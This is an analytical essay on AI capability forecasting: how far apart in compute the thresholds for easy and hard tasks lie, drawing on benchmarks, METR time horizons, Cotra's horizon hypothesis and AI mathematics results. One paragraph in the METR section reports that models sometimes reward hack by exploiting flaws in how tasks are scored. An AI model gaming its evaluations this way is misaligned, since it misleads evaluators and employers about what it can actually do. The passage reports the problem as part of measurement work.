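Tests built to be difficult have often not stayed difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that top models reach near-maximum scores on most benchmarks within years or even months of release.

A recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model at the time scored 0.5%. By July the best score was 30%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September, using two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation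 treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

The model received no extra training between those two scores, so more than a third of the test depended on the software around it. A task can seem to need far more training compute when part of the problem is that the model lacks a better way to keep track of earlier steps. This supports a narrow gap, at least for tasks like these.

But how quickly models reach high scores on tests depends partly on how people choose the tests. Designers have a reason to pick problems a little beyond what current models can do, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero can't be used to compare them. Ho and colleagues found that benchmarks have become harder over time as models have become more capable. If designers always choose problems just beyond current models' abilities, models will keep reaching high scores quickly, even if they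 are still far from being able to do the economy's hardest tasks.

### Correlated scores and distant thresholds

Ho and colleagues place models and benchmarks on one scale with a simple formula:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α is how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research and development, does the same for individual tasks and defines a task's difficulty as the capability at which an agent passes it half the time.

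If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute *C*, the same idea gives the chance of success on task *i*:

success on task *i* = σ(*a*ᵢ × (log₁₀ *C* − *d*ᵢ))

Here *d*ᵢ is the task's threshold, the number of OOMs at which AI succeeds half the time. Suppose the threshold is 30 for answering routine emails and 34 for designing a clinical trial, and that *a* is 1 for both. Five models with different amounts of compute would then perform as follows:

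| Effective training compute | Routine emails | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 50% | 2% |
| 10^31 FLOP | 73% | 5% |
| 10^32 FLOP | 88% | 12% |
| 10^33 FLOP | 95% | 27% |
| 10^34 FLOP | 98% | 50% |

The five models rank in the same order on emails as on trials, and a single factor accounts for everything in the table, but the thresholds for the two tasks are 4 orders of magnitude apart. The rankings would still match perfectly if the threshold for trials were 31 or 44. A high correlation is therefore compatible with a gap of any size between the thresholds.

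Factor analysis also tends to leave out the most distant thresholds. With a threshold of 44, all five models would score practically zero on trials, and an analyst would drop those scores because a column of zeros has no correlation with anything.

In the example, each extra order of magnitude of compute improves performance on both tasks, so the compute that makes a model good at emails also counts toward the compute needed for clinical trials. Progress on easy tasks therefore comes with some progress on the tail, but the hardest task can still require much more compute.

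The slopes matter too, because succeeding half the time is rarely good enough. With a slope of 1, reaching 90% takes 2.2 OOMs more compute than reaching 50%. If the slope for clinical trials were 0.5, that increase would be 4.4 OOMs, and the gap between the two tasks at the 90% mark would be 6.2 OOMs.

### How far apart the thresholds are

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their results can be converted into compute because, within families of models that share the same data and methods, capability rose by about 0.39 units per OOM of training compute. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so a benchmark that GPT-4 solves half of and one that GPT-5 solves half of differ in difficulty by 1.05 units, or 2.7 OOMs. The conversion factor varies between families, so this gap could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.8 OOMs.

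The full spread is wider. The hardest benchmarks in the collection, such as the top tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, were still well beyond GPT-5, although Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, is at the other end and marks zero on the scale, almost 7 OOMs below GPT-5's level. That figure is less meaningful than it looks because WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so a model can get half of them right by guessing.

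So even a method that assumes a single general ability gives thresholds several orders of magnitude apart. The assumption holds up fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains about 81% of the variation, and its errors are mostly due to specialisation. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better than expected at software and worse at identifying where photographs were taken.

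The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI publishes for new models, uses the same method. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores all other models relative to those two. If its points are a simple rescaling of the units above, one OOM of effective compute corresponds to roughly 10 points. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs would therefore be about as large as the advance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This comparison is rough because the conversion comes from small, older models and much recent progress came from teaching models to reason at length.

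Davidson's extrapolation of GPT scores suggested that AI would solve some language benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* gives this more weight than evidence from within one domain, because AI had surpassed the best humans in some domains before it matched even the weakest in others. The distance from a beginner to a champion at Go can also be too wide a measure, because only the very best players earn a living from the game, and too narrow, because it leaves out how much harder other work may be for a machine.

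The reviewer treats the 4 orders of magnitude between language benchmarks as another lower bound that should not be averaged with smaller ones. The reviewer adds that the gap could exceed 8 orders of magnitude if the hardest tasks also need the kind of training that made AlphaStar use so much compute.

But the gap could be smaller than 4 OOMs. It starts at the level where AI can do 20% of cognitive work, which may be above the easiest benchmark. Some benchmarks are also harder than nearly anything people are paid to do, so their thresholds could be above that of the hardest paid task. Adding the two figures to get 8 OOMs is more doubtful, because it assumes that a system for the hardest tasks would need all of AlphaStar's training compute on top of a language model's. The benchmark correlations suggest that at least some of what a model has already learned carries over.

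### Workers' ratings of AI output

Benchmarks are a poor sample of jobs, so ratings from people who do the work are useful. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the MIT FutureTech group, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from the O\*NET database. The workers gave over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the output without edits. Models reached that standard 60% of the time.

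Success depended surprisingly little on how long a task takes a person. Making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 7 percentage points at the average success rate. In METR's data on software and research tasks, the decline is four times as steep, at 1.08. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while the work in their survey is more open-ended.

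The steep pattern is called "crashing waves", because AI would go from failing to succeeding on tasks of a given length within a short time. The flat pattern is called a "rising tide". Models from 2025 did better than earlier ones by about the same amount at every task length. On tasks of an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

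In these results, models could do long tasks soon after short ones. The task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, so models reached the same rate on tasks 100 times longer after about 18 months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Korinek estimated, it grows by 1.5 OOMs in that time.

A flat curve also means that high reliability takes a lot of time and compute to reach. At the same pace, raising success on the hour-and-a-half task from 70% to 90% would take nearly 4 years, or 4 orders of magnitude at Korinek's rate, and reaching 99% would take about 10 years. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of their tasks by 2030 if progress continues at its recent pace. Some of the shortfall may come from the raters. If two workers can disagree about whether a manager would accept a report, even an excellent model will not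 score 100%.

The study's rising tide is also compatible with a wide spread of thresholds. Suppose AI always fails a task below some threshold and always succeeds above it, and that these thresholds are spread evenly over 10 OOMs, regardless of task length. Average success would then rise by 10 percentage points with each OOM, for short and long tasks alike. The chart would show a gradual rise, even though each task went straight from complete failure to complete success and the last did so 10 OOMs after the first. The study's flat curve shows that length is a weak guide to difficulty.

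To find out whether tasks rise together, researchers would have to follow the same tasks across many models. Mertens and colleagues gave each example to only 5 of the 41. They did compare groups of occupations, and there the results favour broad progress. Average success ranged only from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, and newer models improved nearly all the groups by similar amounts. (The high score for repair covers the written side of the job, since the survey left out purely physical tasks.)

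More compute alone may not be enough for long tasks. Among models released at about the same time, those with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks and only modestly on long ones. Newer models, which also have better data and training methods, improved on tasks of all lengths.

### The tasks that tests leave out

All this evidence comes from tasks that are easy to put in a test. None of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used involves a robot. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They also put all the information needed in the prompt and limited replies to 700 words, which rules out work that depends on opening files, using software or talking to people over several days. The last tasks to be automated are likely to require robots or this kind of work, so both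 studies probably sample the lower part of the distribution of thresholds.

However, when testers have widened the sample, results on the new tests have mostly followed the same pattern as results on the old ones. Zhu's paid-work benchmarks measure more realistic work than older exams of academic knowledge, yet scores on them correlate with scores on those exams almost as strongly as with one another. It is therefore reasonable to expect performance on other computer work to improve along with general capability. There is much less reason to expect this for plumbing, or for jobs where it takes months to tell whether the work was good.

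### AI that does AI research

Someone who accepts that the tail of hard tasks is long can still argue that AI does not have to work through it at the present speed. A system with enough general capability could do AI research, and its discoveries would help automate the remaining tasks. The tail would then matter only up to the point where AI can do that research.

Whether this works depends on how early AI can take over research. According to the reviewer, AI research seems to demand deep understanding and creativity, which suggests AI would automate it late. But much of it is programming, which a computer can often check automatically, and benchmarks make progress easy to measure. It also needs little physical work, and AI companies have the skills and the motive to automate their own jobs first. Davidson assumes that research on AI software and hardware is somewhat easier to automate than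 the rest of the economy, so AI might be able to do 40% of that research by the time it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks. In his simulations, this assumption shortens the median time between 20% and full automation from about 4 years to 3.

A simple calculation shows how much it matters where research falls among the tasks. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would raise effective compute by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. The calculation assumes that the hardest task lies 8 OOMs above the 20% mark and that automated research makes progress four times faster.

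| When AI can do AI research | Years from 20% to full automation |
|---|---|
| Never | 16 |
| 2 OOMs above the 20% mark | 7 |
| 6 OOMs above the 20% mark | 13 |

If research is one of the later tasks, automating it saves little compute, because most of the increase in compute has already happened by then. Benchmarks may make research look like an earlier task than it is. *FrontierCS 2* scores agents on set tasks with defined metrics and a human solution to beat. The agents therefore don't have to decide which problem is worth working on, and that could be the hardest part of research.

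Fourfold acceleration may also be an overestimate. Researchers need compute to run experiments that test their ideas, and in Davidson's model a shortage of that compute can limit software progress no matter how many AI researchers there are.

The gap is still 8 orders of magnitude in all three rows of the table. AI research would narrow the gap only if it lowered the thresholds of the hardest tasks by more than those of the easy ones, for example by finding a way for AI to learn manual skills from far fewer demonstrations.

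## Long projects carried out without supervision

Few tests of AI include projects that take a person weeks or months. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gives a reason to expect such projects to need far more training compute than short tasks. (TAI is transformative AI, roughly AI that could make the economy grow ten times faster.)

### The horizon-length hypothesis

Developers train a model by making many small changes to it and keeping those that help. When a model is predicting text, they can tell whether a change helped after every word. When it is running a company, they might have to wait years. The experience a model needs before they can tell is its horizon length, which Cotra measures in seconds of thinking at human speed. Her estimate of training compute is

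training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

where *F* is the compute the model uses per second, *H* is the horizon length in seconds and *P* is the number of parameters. The last part, *K* × *P*^α, is the number of training examples the model needs, each of length *H*.

One of her examples is a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. She assumes 3 billion parameters, 10^11 FLOP per second and a horizon of one hour:

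10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

If trainers could judge the model every second instead of every hour, it would need 3,600 times less training compute. Davidson uses the same proportionality to put 5 orders of magnitude between a horizon of 10 seconds and one of a month. Cotra's median estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI are 10^31 FLOP for a typical horizon of half a minute, 3 × 10^34 for nine hours and 10^38 for a year.

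She thought learning itself was the ability most likely to need a long horizon. AlphaStar practised StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players train for a few. Evolution improved animals' ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, so training a model to learn as efficiently as animals do might take episodes of similar length.

The hypothesis assumes that useful feedback comes only at the end of a task, and Cotra listed several ways around this. Models could imitate experts, get human feedback on each step, or build long decisions out of short pieces of reasoning. Skills learned from predicting text might also transfer to longer work. So she foresaw much of what pretraining on text would contribute, but not how soon developers would combine it with reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use, using problems that a computer can check.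 She thought methods like those on her list were more likely to shorten horizons to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. The blog Cold Takes also expressed doubt that developers would reach transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks.

These methods rule out the version of the hypothesis in which a model learns everything from feedback at the end of long tasks, but not a weaker version in which it learns a few essential skills that way. For example, if 99% of training examples last 10 seconds and 1% last a month, the average is about seven hours, so training takes about 2,600 times as much compute (3.4 orders of magnitude) as it would with 10-second examples alone.

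Cotra's own calculations are just as sensitive to the mix. In one, horizons range from a second to 32 years, each ten times longer than the one before, and each in turn gets a fixed share of the remaining data. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The longer average would require over 100,000 times as much compute.

### METR's time horizons

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task a model can complete, which is different from how long trainers wait for feedback. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their average time on successful attempts as the length of each task. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate at different task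 lengths. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has grown faster since then. The figures below up to February 2026 are METR's, as cited by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last figure is from a report by The Information, as cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

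| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR has revised the series more than once. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and about 3 hours on a larger set. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In a note that month, METR (2026) estimated that errors in measured task lengths might be inflating the best models' 50% horizons, and that correcting for them could cut those horizons by about 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%.

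By then the best models were also solving some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell how much harder a task they could solve. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that time horizons were still doubling, about every 3.6 months.

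Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, which researchers call reward hacking, and this makes the numbers harder to interpret. METR looks for such runs automatically and by hand, and reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose a model passes 6 of 10 day-long tasks but cheats on 2 of the 6. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if METR drops those two tasks. Its 50% horizon could be longer or shorter than a day, depending on how cheating is scored. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who needs the work done, but it can understate ability because the model might have been able to do the task honestly.

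### From task length to compute

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times METR's old 16-hour limit. Reaching that length would take 7 doublings, or 28 months at 4 months each. If effective compute grows by 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, somewhat faster than Korinek's estimate of tenfold, it would increase by 2.8 to 3.5 orders of magnitude in that time. Starting from a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, reaching a working year would take 20 months, and effective compute would increase by 2.0 to 2.5 orders of magnitude.

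We can also compare horizons with compute directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's total research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If they stay in proportion, a horizon 125 times longer needs 125 times the research compute, an increase of 2.1 OOMs. Much of that compute goes into experiments that produce better algorithms, so effective training compute would probably rise by more than that.

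Compute also grows in proportion to horizon length in Cotra's formula. But this match is weak support for her hypothesis, because data and training methods also improved and models grew over the same years, and any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear to be linked in this way.

These conversions are only illustrative. They attribute the whole increase in task length to effective compute, although some of it came from a new emphasis on training models to act as agents. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes METR's warning that this could be a one-time boost. The growth rate of effective compute is uncertain, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that both Cotra and Davidson had set it too low. The starting point is also uncertain, since the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 are 3.7 doublings apart, or 1.5 to 1.9 OOMs on the same assumptions.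 Finally, the conversions measure the distance from current models, which may not be at the 20% mark where Davidson's gap begins.

Horizons might also grow faster than exponentially. A system that could do anything a person can would have no limit on task length, so at some point the horizon would have to go from finite to infinite. AI Futures Project expects a model to need more new skills to go from one-second to one-day tasks than from one-year to 100,000-year tasks. If so, the last few doublings would take less compute than the earlier ones.

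### Messier work and other fields

A one-year horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that AI could do a year of someone's job. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways the tasks differ from real jobs, all of which METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. The people METR timed were also new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and an experienced employee might be much faster.

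The AI agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and they did much worse when METR judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a similar pattern in METR's earlier tests, where agents often did cheap, simple tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder. In a newer test, METR let six models spend up to $10,000 a run trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made this training much faster. The best model gained about 1.5%, and METR estimated that none stayed cheaper than people beyond a budget of about $3,300.

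Workplace data suggest that the gap between how models perform on tests and on ordinary work may be widening. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

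Messiness widens the compute gap only if its effect grows with task length. If messy work always cuts the horizon by a factor of 10, AI needs 3.3 more horizon doublings for short and long tasks alike, or 1.3 to 1.7 OOMs of compute on the assumptions above. If the factor is 3 for an afternoon's work and 100 for a year's, the longer project is delayed much more.

Differences between fields are at least as large. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. If horizons double equally fast in each field, a factor of 40 to 100 amounts to 2.1 to 3.3 OOMs of effective compute, about as much as going from two-day software tasks to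 year-long ones. A short task in one field can therefore need more compute than a very long task in another.

Task length can also be a poor predictor of a model's success within a field. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs whose prices should reflect the hours they take, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. The MIT FutureTech survey of workers likewise found that success fell only slowly as tasks got longer.

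### Ord's constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail at longer tasks. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. If *T* is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

success rate = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

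Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The first ratio roughly fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

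Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit this pattern. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds it to 4 hours 50), so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, about a third as long. Its measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about an eleventh of the 50% horizon.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

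success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The risk of failure is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

| *k* | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | Success on a task 10 times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 1/3 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 1/7 | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 1/21 | 20% |

If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would do worse on short tasks and better on very long ones. The ratio for Opus 4.5 implies a *k* of about 0.48, between the values for people and other agents. But Hamilton's fit to all of the model's results gave a *k* close to that of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspects the discrepancy is noise.

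People's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's tests, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, the success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the prediction for 6 hours.) People's true ability is probably higher than these results show, because participants tended to give up on long tasks, as AI Futures Project notes.

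A falling risk of failure may mean that an agent has learned to correct its mistakes, but it can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. When tasks differ this much, the average success rate falls more slowly with length than it would if all tasks shared the same constant risk, even if the risk is constant within each task.

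The compute gap depends less on how far the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon than on whether the ratio between them stays the same as tasks get longer. At Opus 4.5's ratio, an employer who needs 80% reliability instead of 50% has to wait for another 3.4 doublings of the horizon, or 1.4 to 1.7 OOMs of compute. If the ratio is stable, the extra compute is the same for hour-long and month-long tasks, so the gap doesn't change. METR's original paper supports a stable ratio, since the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. Much less is known about higher reliability standards. Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve implies, and Ord thinks there isn't enough data to tell which curve is right.

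### Splitting long projects into short ones

People rarely do a year-long project as one continuous task. According to AI Futures Project, they break it into a series of smaller goals, using memory, planning and the ability to learn. If AI could do the same, it might not need a year-long horizon.

Splitting a long project into pieces helps most when someone can check each piece. Suppose a project takes 20 days and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right. Without checks, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing without a mistake. If a reliable check at the end of each day lets the agent repeat failed work, each day's work takes two attempts on average, and the project takes about 40 days.

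METR already doesn't count work as a long task if it splits easily into short ones. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. So the length of a job is a poor measure of the time horizon it requires. An accountant may work 2,000 hours a year without doing a task that takes more than a week.

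But some long work depends on what happened earlier. An agent that rejects a design in January has to remember why in June. AI Futures Project describes Claude forgetting where it was in a Pokémon game and repeating things it had already done. More training may help, but so may better software around the model, which helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Learning on the job is harder to replace with software. METR chose a month as a milestone partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. Many months-long projects also involve other people, and METR has no tasks in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges. If models can learn such work only by practising whole projects, Cotra's formula applies and training becomes very expensive. AI Futures Project points out that playing a billion ten-hour video games would take 10 billion hours. But developers can run models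 much faster than human thought, so for work done entirely on a computer, the main limit is the cost of compute.

Late feedback from the outside world could delay automation for years but barely widen the compute gap. A model might plan a clinical trial in minutes, but nobody can speed up the patients' recovery. Waiting uses almost no compute, as Cotra noted, so a slow outcome limits how many examples developers can collect without adding much to the compute each one takes. Horizon length should widen the gap most for work that a model can practise on a computer but that nobody can judge until the end, such as designing a large software system whose flaws appear only when all the parts run together.

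## New results in mathematics and science

Under the long-tail argument, new research is among the tasks that need the most compute. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* says people once expected mathematics to be one of the last fields AI would transform. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalls a conference where 80% of the mathematicians thought larger language models could not possibly solve open research problems.

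Erdil predicted the opposite in 2024, and he was right about mathematics. AI began solving famous open problems in 2026. But that same year, researchers gave AI agents two ordinary research questions in computer science, and experts rejected both resulting papers. "New research" therefore seems to cover work at very different levels of difficulty.

### Problems a computer can score

The first discoveries came from problems where a program could score every attempt. In FunSearch (2023), Google DeepMind had a language model write short programs, ran each one, and gave the best back to the model to improve. After about a million samples, the system found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring code and supplied the outline of the program.

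DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into Lean. Some problems took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six. AlphaEvolve (2025) returned to searching for programs, with stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needed.

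Progress was even faster on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test. Its problems are at research level, but their authors already know the answers. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, which has 43 Tier 4 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on those problems in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

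Models went from failing nearly all of these problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months. If effective compute grew by 1 to 1.5 OOMs a year, it grew by 1.2 to 1.8 OOMs in that time. This is an upper estimate of how much the extra compute mattered, since training methods changed too. Such a small increase suggests that the problems were similar in difficulty, as expected when authors aim them all at the same level. The difficulty of open problems isn't limited in this way, and some may be beyond any known method.

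### From literature searches to new proofs

Many of the open problems that AI companies have tried come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that the model had found solutions other people had already published. Literature searches like this are useful, but they don't show that a model can discover anything.

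Some later results were collaborations between people and AI models. Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor at UCLA who now works at OpenAI, had spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method without making progress. He solved it with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings, catching the model's errors and choosing which ideas to pursue.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and each result settled a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. Soon afterwards, two models already on sale proved one of the ten results, that nonsofic groups exist, in their ordinary chat interfaces. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves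 Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi concludes that the barrier is often just asking the right question.

If so, the problem had needed less compute than its long history suggested, and nobody had noticed. But whoever repeated the proof already knew that one existed and which way the answer went, which is a large hint because mathematicians often don't know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

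### Sixty-eight conjectures on a fixed budget

Announcements like these leave out how many problems the companies tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his site that were still open in August 2026, looking for those that seemed hardest and most interesting. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help, within 72 hours and for at most $300.

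GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often on larger budgets, which raised the total to 5. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
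| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Settling Conjecture 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, cost less than paying a mathematician for a week. Most of the other problems remained unsolved.

These results look like a heavy tail, but they are too few to show its shape. Spending rose 11-fold between the benchmark run and the full set of attempts, while the number of solved conjectures rose from 2 to 5. If the number solved grows as a power of spending, then

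solved = 5 × (spending ÷ $220,000)^0.38

and solving half the list would take about 150 times as much money, or 2.2 OOMs. But if the number left unsolved shrinks as a power of spending, as it would under a Pareto tail, then

unsolved = 63 × (spending ÷ $220,000)^(−0.019)

and solving half the list would take another 14 OOMs. Both curves fit the two observations exactly.

Some of the failures may also come from writing the proof in Lean, not from the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which OpenAI's 18-page disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the original could cite.

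A newer model soon achieved more than the extra spending on Astra had. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of them, including claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately) and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis (about the distribution of prime numbers).

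People seem to have contributed little to the individual proofs. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that everyone should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the compute used on each problem, but the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription.

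The same model had needed far more compute for its most famous result. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, relays a report that more than 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

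If all the agents ran the whole time, and an hour of one agent's work used as much compute as an hour of ChatGPT Pro, the Navier–Stokes solution took about 300,000 times as much compute as an average result in the October release. That is a difference of 5.5 orders of magnitude, which is wide for problems that one model solved within weeks of each other. But OpenAI may have used much more compute than the problem required, because a company racing a rival has little reason to economise. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it put millions of dollars of compute into the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

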